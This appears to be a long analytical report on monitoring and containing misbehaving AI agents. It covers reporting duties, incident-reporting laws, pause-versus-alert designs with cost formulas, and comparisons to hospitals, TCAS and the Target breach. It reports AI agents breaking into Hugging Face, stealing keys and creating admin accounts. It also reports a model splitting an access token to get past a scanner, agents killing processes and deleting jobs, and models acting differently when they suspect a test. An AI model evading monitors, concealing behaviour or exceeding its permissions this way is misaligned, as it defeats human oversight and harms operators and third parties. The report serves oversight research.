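It is also uncertain whether the duty has saved lives. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states that adopted different versions of the rule at different times, and found that a mandatory duty to warn was associated with a 5% rise in homicides. This may be because patients stop confiding in therapists who have to report them, or because therapists avoid patients who seem dangerous. The estimate is hard to accept as it stands, because people in therapy commit a small share of all homicides,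 and their share would have to grow enormously to raise the total by 5%. Other changes in those states could explain some of the rise. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that more reporting means fewer deaths.

### The case for privacy

People tell chatbots things that they tell no one else, and many who write about violence are frightened or angry, or are working on a novel. If they expect a company to pass their words to the police, some will stop writing about violent thoughts, and the chatbot then can't suggest help. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that Wikipedia's articles on terrorism-related subjects abruptly lost readers after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading the articles was legal.

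Users can also switch to another company's AI. OpenAI says that after a series of cautious replies in autumn 2025, Van Rootselaar complained about the new models and said she would use other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then dropped by more than 90%. She was reacting to the replies, since no one had reported her. But if reporting has the same effect, a strict company will no longer be able to monitor the most dangerous users, because they will move to laxer companies. A rule for the whole industry would reduce this problem, though people could still run open models on their own computers.

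A mistaken report to the police can do serious damage. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental-health crisis, and in some countries the police are a threat to dissidents. Police also usually need legal authority to obtain someone's messages, and a company that volunteers them bypasses that safeguard. OpenAI reported 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026. A broad referral policy could easily produce more disclosures than that, without a judge's involvement.

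Companies already report some users in large numbers. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, about 700 a day, to the American clearing house for them. Those reports mostly concern existing material that the law forbids, so reviewers can check it. Reports about future violence require a prediction about a person who may have done nothing illegal.

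These objections seem strongest against automatic reports to the police, and weaker against a middle step. OpenAI already notifies parents in rare cases of acute distress if they have linked their account to their teenager's, and in April it was preparing a feature to let adults name someone for it to notify. An independent threat assessment service could take cases that worry reviewers but don't meet the test for reporting to the police, and delete the data if it found nothing. This would have suited the June 2025 case better than either option OpenAI had, but the service would need money, legal authority and staff in many countries. In the letter, O'Leary offers a more modest step, a direct point of contact with Canadian police.

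### Legal deadlines for AI incidents

New laws require AI companies to report certain incidents to governments within a fixed time. These laws mainly cover failures of the models and their security, and none of the American ones sets a threshold for reporting a dangerous user.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The enacted law does count from discovery, although an analysis for the California State Assembly counts from the incident itself. Under Illinois's SB 315, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement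 on signing the law in December 2025.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its voluntary code of practice for these models sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm.

| Rules | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
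| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering that risk | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours | The state, which is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Learning of the incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
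| Illinois, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Learning of the incident | 24 hours | Police or a public safety authority |
| EU code of practice | Learning that the model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The American deadlines are less strict than they look because few events trigger them. In California, a critical safety incident means one of four things: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Assembly's analysis describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause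 more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Illinois definition, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, begins the same way.

The flag on Van Rootselaar's account would not have triggered any of these deadlines. A user's violent conversations are not an incident in this sense, and even the shooting would probably not qualify in California, because fewer than 50 people died and OpenAI had not lost control of a model. The alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 would probably not have counted either. Nobody had been hurt, so only the category for deception could apply, and that category excludes tests designed to elicit deception. Both warnings came while there was still time to act, but the laws mostly cover what happens after that time has passed.

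The same laws give limited help to employees who disagree with a decision. SB 315 protects whistleblowers, but it defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A reviewer who thinks the police should know about a ChatGPT user may well fall outside that definition.

### Does a deadline for reporting speed up containment?

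There is no direct evidence that deadlines for reporting incidents to the government help. California's law is less than a year old, and the New York and Illinois deadlines have not taken effect. The supporters' argument is plausible, though. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says that governments need to hear about critical incidents so that they can intervene before a catastrophe. A deadline may also force a company to decide in advance who assesses an incident and who can speak for the company. Those same people can order a shutdown.

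But an AI agent can do a lot in 72 hours. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its systems in under 13 hours, so a company could meet even a 24-hour deadline after all the damage was done. An AI company can also file its report on time while the hazard continues, because the deadline applies only to the report. The hospital deadlines attached to NEWS2 instead set how soon a clinician should be at the bedside.

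A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 break-in until August. If the incident had met the legal definition, California's 15-day reporting deadline would have started running only then, and a company that never searched its logs would never have had to report it. A deadline also gives lawyers a reason to argue about whether an event is an "incident" yet, which could delay recognition.

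Data breach disclosure laws are the nearest comparison. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the fact that American states adopted these laws at different times to estimate that they cut identity theft from breaches by about 6%. This effect is encouraging but modest, and the estimate doesn't show how the laws worked. Companies may have improved their security, or warned customers may have protected themselves, and neither would require companies to contain breaches faster.

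Reports on AI incidents may help most through that second route. OpenAI's disclosure led to detection at Anthropic by prompting it to search its own logs, but that disclosure was public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and other developers may learn little from the anonymised yearly summary the state must publish.

The reports could at least provide the missing evidence. California requires them to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack. It does not require them to state when a monitor first flagged the activity, when a person recognised the danger or when the company contained it. If every report included those three times, a state could measure response intervals within a few years and see whether they were getting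 shorter.

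## Should a monitor stop an agent before a person has decided?

If nobody has decided how to respond to a flag within a set time, the system takes a default action. In many monitoring systems, the default is to let the agent continue. The alternative is for the monitor to stop the agent first and a person to check afterwards, but this interrupts the agent unnecessarily whenever the monitor is wrong.

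### Four arrangements

Suppose that at 3 a.m. a monitor flags an agent that is starting to copy a company's passwords to an outside server. If the monitor only sends an alert, the agent carries on unless somebody stops it. If the alert has a deadline, the agent carries on, but the system pauses it if nobody clears the flag within 30 minutes. If the system pauses first, the agent halts at once and a person can resume it. If the monitor blocks, it refuses the action before it runs.

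| Arrangement | Reviewer is asleep | Reviewer is unsure | Reviewer wrongly dismisses the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | Copying continues until morning | Copying probably continues | Copying continues |
| Alert with a deadline | Copying continues for 30 minutes | Copying continues for 30 minutes | Copying continues |
| Pause first | Agent stays paused | Agent stays paused | Copying resumes |
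| Block | Nothing leaves the network | Nothing leaves the network | Nothing leaves, unless the reviewer can override the block |

A good default protects against a reviewer who is asleep or hesitant, but it does much less against one who is mistaken. Blocking does protect against a mistaken reviewer, but a person may not get the chance to correct the monitor when it is wrong. If the agent was really making an authorised backup, an alert takes only a reviewer's time, a pause delays the backup until somebody wakes up, and a block makes it fail.

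A deadline also needs software to enforce it. If a person has to stop the agent when time runs out, an unanswered page leaves the agent running, just as it would if the monitor only sent alerts.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a flag is genuine, c the cost of a needless pause, and L the expected loss from waiting for a person when the hazard is real. Pausing wastes c if the flag is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c. Waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Pausing is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

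pause when p > c ÷ (c + L)

If a needless pause costs $20,000 and waiting when the hazard is real costs $2 million, the company should pause the agent whenever the chance that a flag is correct exceeds 20,000 ÷ 2,020,000, or about 1%. It should therefore pause even if 49 out of 50 such flags are false.

The monitor that raised ten real flags among 1,000 false ones is almost exactly at this threshold. Pausing on every flag would waste $20 million and avoid about $20 million in losses. Human reviewers would probably start to skim flags that are mostly false, but software can pause on every one without becoming less reliable.

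One rough public figure for L comes from Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), in which experts said the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That excludes staff time, delayed research and the harm to Hugging Face. With c still at $20,000, the threshold would be between 0.13% and 0.5%. But L is an average over all genuine hazards, and most would not end in a break-in. If one in 20 did and the rest did no harm, the threshold would be between about 3% and 9%.

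### Fast agents and easy restarts

L depends on how much an agent can do before a person acts. In a simple model, a genuine hazard causes a $2 million loss at a random moment, after an average time S (following an exponential distribution). If a person takes time T to stop the agent, then:

L = $2 million × (1 − e^(−T/S))

The table gives L and the resulting threshold, with c at $20,000.

| Average time until the damage | Person acts after 30 minutes | Person acts after 8 hours |
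|---|---|---|
| 13 hours | $75,000; pause above 21% | $919,000; pause above 2.1% |
| 1 hour | $787,000; pause above 2.5% | $2.0 million; pause above 1.0% |
| 5 minutes | $2.0 million; pause above 1.0% | $2.0 million; pause above 1.0% |

The 13-hour row roughly matches the agents at Hugging Face. With an agent that slow and a reviewer who responds in half an hour, it makes sense to wait unless the hazard is fairly likely. At night, when it may be eight hours before anyone looks, the same agent should be paused even if the hazard is only about a tenth as likely. With an agent that needs only five minutes, a reviewer who takes half an hour is hardly better than one who takes all night.

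Engineers can also lower the threshold by making pauses cheaper. A needless pause might cost $20,000 if a long run has to restart from the beginning, but $200 if the software saves the agent's progress and a person can resume it with a click. With L at $2 million, a $200 pause lowers the threshold to 0.01%, or one flag in 10,000.

How disruptive a stop is also depends on how much it halts. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. If a system can halt a single agent or test, staff can intervene with much less disruption, so they can act on weaker evidence.

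### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a pause prevents the loss, but a person may resume a dangerous agent. If reviewers uphold only a fraction k of the pauses on dangerous agents, the benefit of pausing one shrinks from L to k × L, and the threshold becomes c ÷ (c + k × L). Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If reviewers upheld pauses at the same rate, the 1% threshold would rise to about 7%.

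A fixed c also doesn't capture how interruptions add up. One needless pause is a nuisance, but after 20 a user may turn the monitor off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions in its coding tool, Claude Code, start in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it can write. If risks are spread evenly across users, a monitor that stops 90% of hazards but drives away a fifth of its users stops only 72% of hazards overall, fewer than one that stops 85% and keeps all its users.

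The company bears the whole cost of a needless pause, but much of the loss from a break-in falls on other people. If the company counts only a tenth of a $2 million loss as its own, it will wait to pause the agent until a hazard is 9% likely instead of 1%.

Finally, p is hard to estimate. A monitor usually produces a score, and staff can turn that score into a probability only by investigating enough flags to see how many were real. At a threshold of 1%, they would need to investigate several hundred, since 100 flags might easily contain anywhere from zero to three real hazards.

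### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI sets a deadline for responding to serious alerts about its research systems. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who have half an hour to show that the flag is false or pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers.

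The burden of proof probably matters more than the half hour. People who must prove that a hazard is real before stopping an agent will stop it only when p is high. If they must instead prove that the flag is false before letting the agent continue, they will stop it at almost any p, which is right when L is very large.

But the rule still relies on people to stop the agent. In August OpenAI was working on software that would terminate evaluations if paged staff did not respond quickly. Without it, an evaluation keeps running if everyone sleeps through the page. The full process, including the alert, can also take an hour. In the model above, an agent that needs 13 hours on average to do its damage has a 7% chance of doing it within that hour, while one that needs an hour on average has a 63% chance.

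OpenAI lets a monitor pause a model built to work alone for very long periods before a person has reviewed what the model did. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that OpenAI's older controls judged one action at a time, and that the model found ways around them. When a scanner blocked it from using an access token, the model split the token into two pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and built the monitor, which reads the whole sequence of actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

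OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less, but it doesn't say how many pauses were unnecessary.

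Letting the user decide whether the agent should continue is convenient, because the user knows what the task was. But the user also wants the task finished and may know nothing about the systems the agent has reached. A security team would take longer to decide but has less incentive to let the agent continue.

Anthropic's classifier for test environments ends the whole task when it detects an escape attempt, aggressive probing or unexpected internet access. Tests are a sensible place for the strictest arrangement, because companies run them thousands of times and losing one run matters little. Ending runs early may distort the results, though, because the stopped runs are likely to include some in which the model was at its most resourceful. A test that scores those runs as failures could understate what the model can do.

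Training needs a different version of the classifier, because a model that earned less reward whenever it was caught could learn to evade the classifier instead of learning to behave. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for training environments to avoid creating this incentive, but it doesn't say how. At the end of August, some high-risk environments were still paused until staff could review them or deploy an updated classifier.

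For everyday coding, Anthropic uses a milder kind of block, called auto mode. The classifier blocks an action and returns a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. If no person is there, it ends the process. Anthropic argues that this makes mistakes tolerable, because a false alarm leads to one retry instead of ending the session. This makes c in the formula very small.

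OpenAI's Auto-review does much the same when an agent asks to act outside its sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

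### How often do they stop the wrong thing?

Few companies publish both kinds of error, but there are some figures for coding agents. The table includes an outside test by researchers from two universities, HKUST and ETH Zurich, as reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| System | Harmless actions stopped | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode, first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
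| Anthropic's auto mode, both stages | 0.4% | 17% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour |
| Auto mode, university test | 19.8% | 81.0% |

Anthropic measured false stops on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the full system could be between about 9% and 30%. OpenAI's 0.9% figure may overstate false stops, since users approve some requests they should refuse.

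The first stage of Anthropic's system is a quick check that leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first has caught and releases most of them. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the second stage releases about 810 harmless actions and one dangerous one, so p for the released actions is about 0.13%. Releasing them is right if a false stop does a hundredth as much harm as a miss, but wrong if it does a thousandth as much. Since a false stop in auto mode usually means only a retry, Anthropic may have made the system too lenient for agents that can do serious damage.

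Even a false-stop rate of 0.4% per action becomes noticeable in long sessions. If errors are independent, an agent has a 33% chance of at least one false stop in 100 actions and an 87% chance in 500. This would be intolerable if every false stop ended the session.

Auto mode did far worse in the university test, where it missed 115 of 142 risky actions and 22 of its 49 stops were needless. The test used 128 scenarios built from four routine tasks, such as cleaning up old branches of code or cancelling a job, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. These requests were harder than ordinary traffic. The miss rate also includes any risky action that never reached the classifier, such as an edit to a file inside the user's project, which auto mode allows without a check.

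Anthropic found the same weakness in its analysis. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. This mistake is easy to make when a user asks an agent to "clean up" something. Auto mode will therefore probably work best when users give precise instructions, and its rates from ordinary traffic don't reliably predict how it will handle vague ones.

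Some evidence suggests that automatic blocking reduces harm in real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Because users chose their own mode, differences between users or tasks may explain part of the gap. Auto mode also stopped an agent at Anthropic that was trying to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. In contrast, offline monitors flagged two mass deletions by Mythos Preview only after the jobs were gone.

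### Pilots and collision warnings

Aircraft designers have faced the same choice for years. A collision-avoidance system called TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and, when one is on course to come too close, commands the pilot to climb, descend or level off. On most aircraft the pilot has to carry out the command, and is supposed to do so within seconds.

Pilots often don't correctly follow commands from TCAS, the onboard system that tells them how to avoid a collision. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. Of the 1,032 initial commands that could be assessed, pilots had followed 38% correctly after eight seconds. In 34% of cases, the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the one commanded. A second method, which allowed for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft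 can change course, put correct responses at 55%, with another 31% in the right direction but too weak. Michalski and Drozdowski think the first method may overcount opposite responses. For commands to climb or descend, though, compliance never exceeded 33% by either method.

Pilots are more likely to disregard commands because they trust their own judgement than because of alarm fatigue. The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours and only 1,256 initial commands, or about one for every 7,000 hours, so most pilots rarely see one. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA not followed* surveyed 3,800 pilots, who said they had not followed 15% of commands, most often because they could see the other aircraft. That can't be the only reason, since the radar study also found poor compliance at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time. The gap between 15%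 and the radar figures suggests that many pilots believe they complied when they did not.

Airbus has a function that lets the autopilot, if switched on, follow a collision-avoidance command automatically. By September 2021, about a third of A330s and of the A320 family operated with it, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*, by the European air traffic research body SESAR Joint Undertaking, reports that automatic response cut the delay in following the command to no more than four seconds in a Toulouse trial. The organisation's modelling found significant benefits when the delay was within that limit.

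Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that they fully complied with the advisories in 68% of runs. Automatic response increased full compliance but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance for commands to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Automation can therefore make an unusual case worse even when it improves the usual one, and an average would hide this.

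The comparison supports automatic action when a person has only seconds to respond, even if alarms are rare and the person is highly trained. It is weaker evidence about AI monitors, because TCAS deals with one well-defined hazard that it can measure directly, whereas a monitor has to infer from text whether an agent has gone too far. Collisions are also too rare for these studies to show how many the autopilot prevents.

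### The case against automatic stopping

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave a service offline, and one defending a network against an attack may leave it exposed. Someone who learned what triggers the monitor could also plant suspicious text to shut down a company's agents. Designers can reduce the risk of an outage by letting an agent finish or reverse a step before it halts, but they have to plan this for each kind of task, and the delay gives a dangerous agent a little more time to act.

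Lost work is the more common problem, but saved progress and retries can make it small. Misplaced trust is harder to fix. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Users therefore have fewer occasions to check what it is doing, and may not be watching when the classifier misses something. This matters little for the average tester, who approved most dangerous commands anyway. But replacing a careful engineer who misses 5% of dangerous actions with a classifier that misses 17% would more than triple the number that get through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

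A blocker also covers only part of what an agent does. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review cannot protect against a scheming model, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

These objections are strongest for agents that run live services, where a needless stop can cause an outage and an expert may be on hand. They are weak for hacking tests, where a needless stop loses one run out of thousands but an agent that escapes can attack someone else's servers. In those tests, it is hard to justify letting the agent continue while people discuss the flag.

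## How far does the hospital evidence apply to AI agents?

Most of the controlled evidence on slow responses to warnings comes from hospitals. Applying it to AI agents requires an argument by analogy, with four premises:

- Warning signs usually come before harm.
- Staff have a way to stop the harm once they recognise it.
- The longer they wait, the worse the outcome.
- The same features of an organisation cause delay in both settings, such as a heavy alarm load, unclear ownership and staff without the authority to act.

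If all four hold, changes that shorten delays in hospitals should also reduce harm from agents. This conclusion is no more certain than the hospital evidence, which is stronger for automated warnings than for response teams.

### Testing the premises

Warnings did come before harm at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff saw signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and the breach began on 11 July. According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file to its storage service on 20 April, 82 days before the breach, though a stray file looks like a warning only in hindsight.

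The hospital evidence fits other cases less well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins that the company found only by going back through old transcripts, so any warning signs in them went unnoticed at the time. Monitors flagged Mythos Preview's mass deletions only after the jobs were gone. Warnings are therefore most useful for hazards that build up over many steps.

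The evidence that staff can stop an agent is stronger. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of an alert, and OpenAI's responders stopped theirs once they decided to. But stopping the agent is not enough when the harm can continue without it, for example after someone has copied stolen data elsewhere.

AI companies can measure the harm caused by delay more directly than hospitals can. Patients whose nurses call late differ from other patients, so researchers struggle to tell which deaths the delay caused. An agent's log lists everything it did between the alert and the shutdown, none of which it would have done if staff had stopped it at the alert. On 19 July, for example, agents at OpenAI read 956 secrets while responders were still investigating.

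The claim about organisations is mostly an assumption, though there are resemblances. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Its technical report adds that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual incident categories and may need several specialist teams. Hospital patients can get stuck between specialties in much the same way.

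But the resemblance between hospital and AI incidents is weak evidence, because anyone who reads an incident looking for a failure to recognise, relay or react will nearly always find one. A proper test would plant the same hazards in many teams and compare how quickly they respond. No company has published such a test.

| Premise | Evidence from AI | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs come before harm | Supported for hazards that build up slowly | Most serious incidents leave no trace before the harm |
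| Staff can stop the harm | Well supported while the agent is still running | Hazards often continue after every known agent has stopped |
| Delay makes it worse | Supported by the logs of a few incidents | Late containment does no more damage than early containment |
| The same features cause delay | Assumed | Teams with clear owners and few false alarms respond no faster |

### Preventing trouble in the first place

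Rescue is worth studying in hospitals partly because complication rates differ little between good and bad hospitals, so treatment after a complication explains most of the gap in deaths. With AI agents, however, the rate at which trouble starts varies enormously.

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the software and instructions of OpenAI's commercial coding product cut the rate by more than 99% compared with the lightweight instructions used in research. The choice of model matters too. In AISI's hacking test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Other models did so in one of 79 runs.

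Suppose a company has 100 hazards a year and contains half of them in time. If it learns to contain 90%, ten a year still cause harm. If it instead cuts the number of hazards a hundredfold and still contains half, one causes harm every two years. Such prevention isn't always possible, because companies deliberately run hacking tests without the usual safeguards to see what a model can do. A fast response matters most in those tests.

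### Concealment

Patients sometimes play down their symptoms, but their oxygen level does not depend on whether they think a nurse is watching. A model, however, may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

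A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to distinguish the two, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. If models behave better when they suspect a test, their ordinary behaviour is worse than the audits suggest.

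A monitor can also go wrong by believing what a model writes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A reviewer who accepted the model's reasoning would dismiss a genuine flag, even if the model was not deliberately deceiving anyone.

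Concealment makes the absence of a flag less reassuring. Suppose 1% of sessions are hazardous and a monitor catches 95% of those. A session with no flag then has about a 0.05% chance of being hazardous. If half of the hazardous sessions involve concealment, and the monitor catches only 10% of those and still 95% of the rest, the chance rises to about 0.5%. Staff would see fewer flags and might conclude that the models had improved.

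So far, concealment from people has played a small part in the known incidents. METR found few signs of it in the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The hospital comparison therefore fits the incidents of 2026 better than it may fit later ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

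### Copies that fail together

One patient's crisis gives hospital staff little reason to worry about the patient in the next bed, unless an infection is spreading. But copies of an AI model share its weaknesses, so one situation can cause many copies to fail at once.

Hospital staffing ratios are a poor guide to how many reviewers an AI company needs, because a shared flaw can make many agents misbehave at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each misbehave on 1% of days. If they do so independently, about ten misbehave on a typical day, and more than 20 do so on fewer than one day in 500. If a shared flaw sets them all off together, none misbehave on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 misbehave on the other. The average is ten a day in both cases. A team that can handle 20 flags a day would cope easily with the independent failures but would need 50 days to clear the flags from one shared failure.

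About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, though they were influencing one another through their message board. A shared test environment can have a similar effect. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

Monitors can also share weaknesses. Three monitors that each miss 10% of hazards would together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but still 10% if all three missed the same hazards. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its incident and now wants overlapping controls that do not depend on one another.

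Shared weaknesses do make responding easier in one way, because people who recognise a hazard in one agent know where else to look and can stop every copy. A doctor who finds a blood clot in one patient can't treat the whole ward for it. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down the whole family of research models, though it missed one version until 29 July.

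### What a pause can undo

Staff can stop an agent at once and often resume it later from saved progress, whereas a patient's illness continues while the team discusses it. Treatment also carries risks, and a response team leaves other patients behind when it answers a call. Hospitals therefore have good reason to require stronger evidence before acting than AI companies need before pausing an agent, at least where a needless pause does little harm.

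Pausing agents does not remove what they have left behind. During the July attacks, agents stored a stolen signing key and code for forging administrator passes in OpenAI's storage service. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found this material and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents could not have prevented that. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that had carried agents' messages. They also had to rebuild the compromised cluster.

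Restarting can also be slow if staff first have to fix what went wrong. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its own incident. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests.

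### Few outcomes to count

The SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts could compare deaths among 60,055 patients, but Anthropic found only four break-ins when it searched 481 million transcripts. A count of four is compatible with a long-run average of about one to ten over the same amount of activity, so next year's count could double or halve by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new rule had halved such incidents, a company would need roughly 50 of them before the change and 25 after, which is more than it would want to wait for.

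Companies can, however, rehearse their response by replaying the same incident many times, which hospitals can't do with a patient's decline. Järviniemi and colleagues put models back into a copy of the situation that had gone wrong. A company could do the same with an alert. For instance, it could show the port sweep of 27 June to 50 responders, require half of them to either prove the alert false or stop the run, and time all 50.

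Rehearsals are an imperfect test because models may recognise a simulation, and people who know it is a drill will pay more attention than usual. Even a large improvement in a drill would not prove that fewer people would be harmed in real use. In the MERIT trial, calls to response teams almost tripled, with no clear effect on deaths.

### Computer security as a closer comparison

Monitoring AI agents is more like computer security than like medicine in four ways. Network intruders hide, use the same method against many machines and leave ways back in, and defenders can often disconnect a machine and reconnect it later.

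One of its best-known failures happened at the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs it from press reports and experts' analyses. Attackers stole the network credentials of a refrigeration contractor, entered Target's network on 12 November 2013 and installed software on its tills that copied customers' card details.

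On 30 November the attackers installed a second program to send the data out, and Target's intrusion detection software raised urgent alerts. It raised more on 2 and 3 December, when they updated the program. Antivirus software had already flagged the same server around 28 November. Target's security team neither reacted to the alarms nor let the software delete the program automatically.

The attackers began taking data on 2 December, two days after the first urgent alert. Target told Congress that it did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. It removed most of the malicious software on 15 December, so the response interval was 15 days from the first urgent alert. The attackers took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

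The case supports the idea that warnings come first, that a remedy exists and that delay does harm. It is much less clear why nobody acted. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee suggests that staff could have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. But the committee's report does not include the number of alarms or who was responsible for deciding whether to act.

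### Alarm load among security analysts

Other research shows that false alarms are a heavy burden in security. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security operations centre workers and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). The workers confirmed that their tools raise a great many false alarms and attributed most alarms to legitimate activity in their own organisations. These alarms are like hospital alarms that are correct but need no treatment, because the software has detected something real but harmless.

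Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, gave one group of participants a set of alarms that was 50% false and another group a set that was 86% false. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and its precision (the share of alarms it called real that were real) was 47% lower. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught.

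That drop in precision may be mostly due to the smaller share of real alarms. Someone who confirms 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones will have a precision of 80% when half the alarms are real, and 39% when only 14% are. The experiment is better evidence that false alarms slow people down than that they make people careless, which is also the safest reading of the hospital studies.

### How long intruders stay, and who finds them

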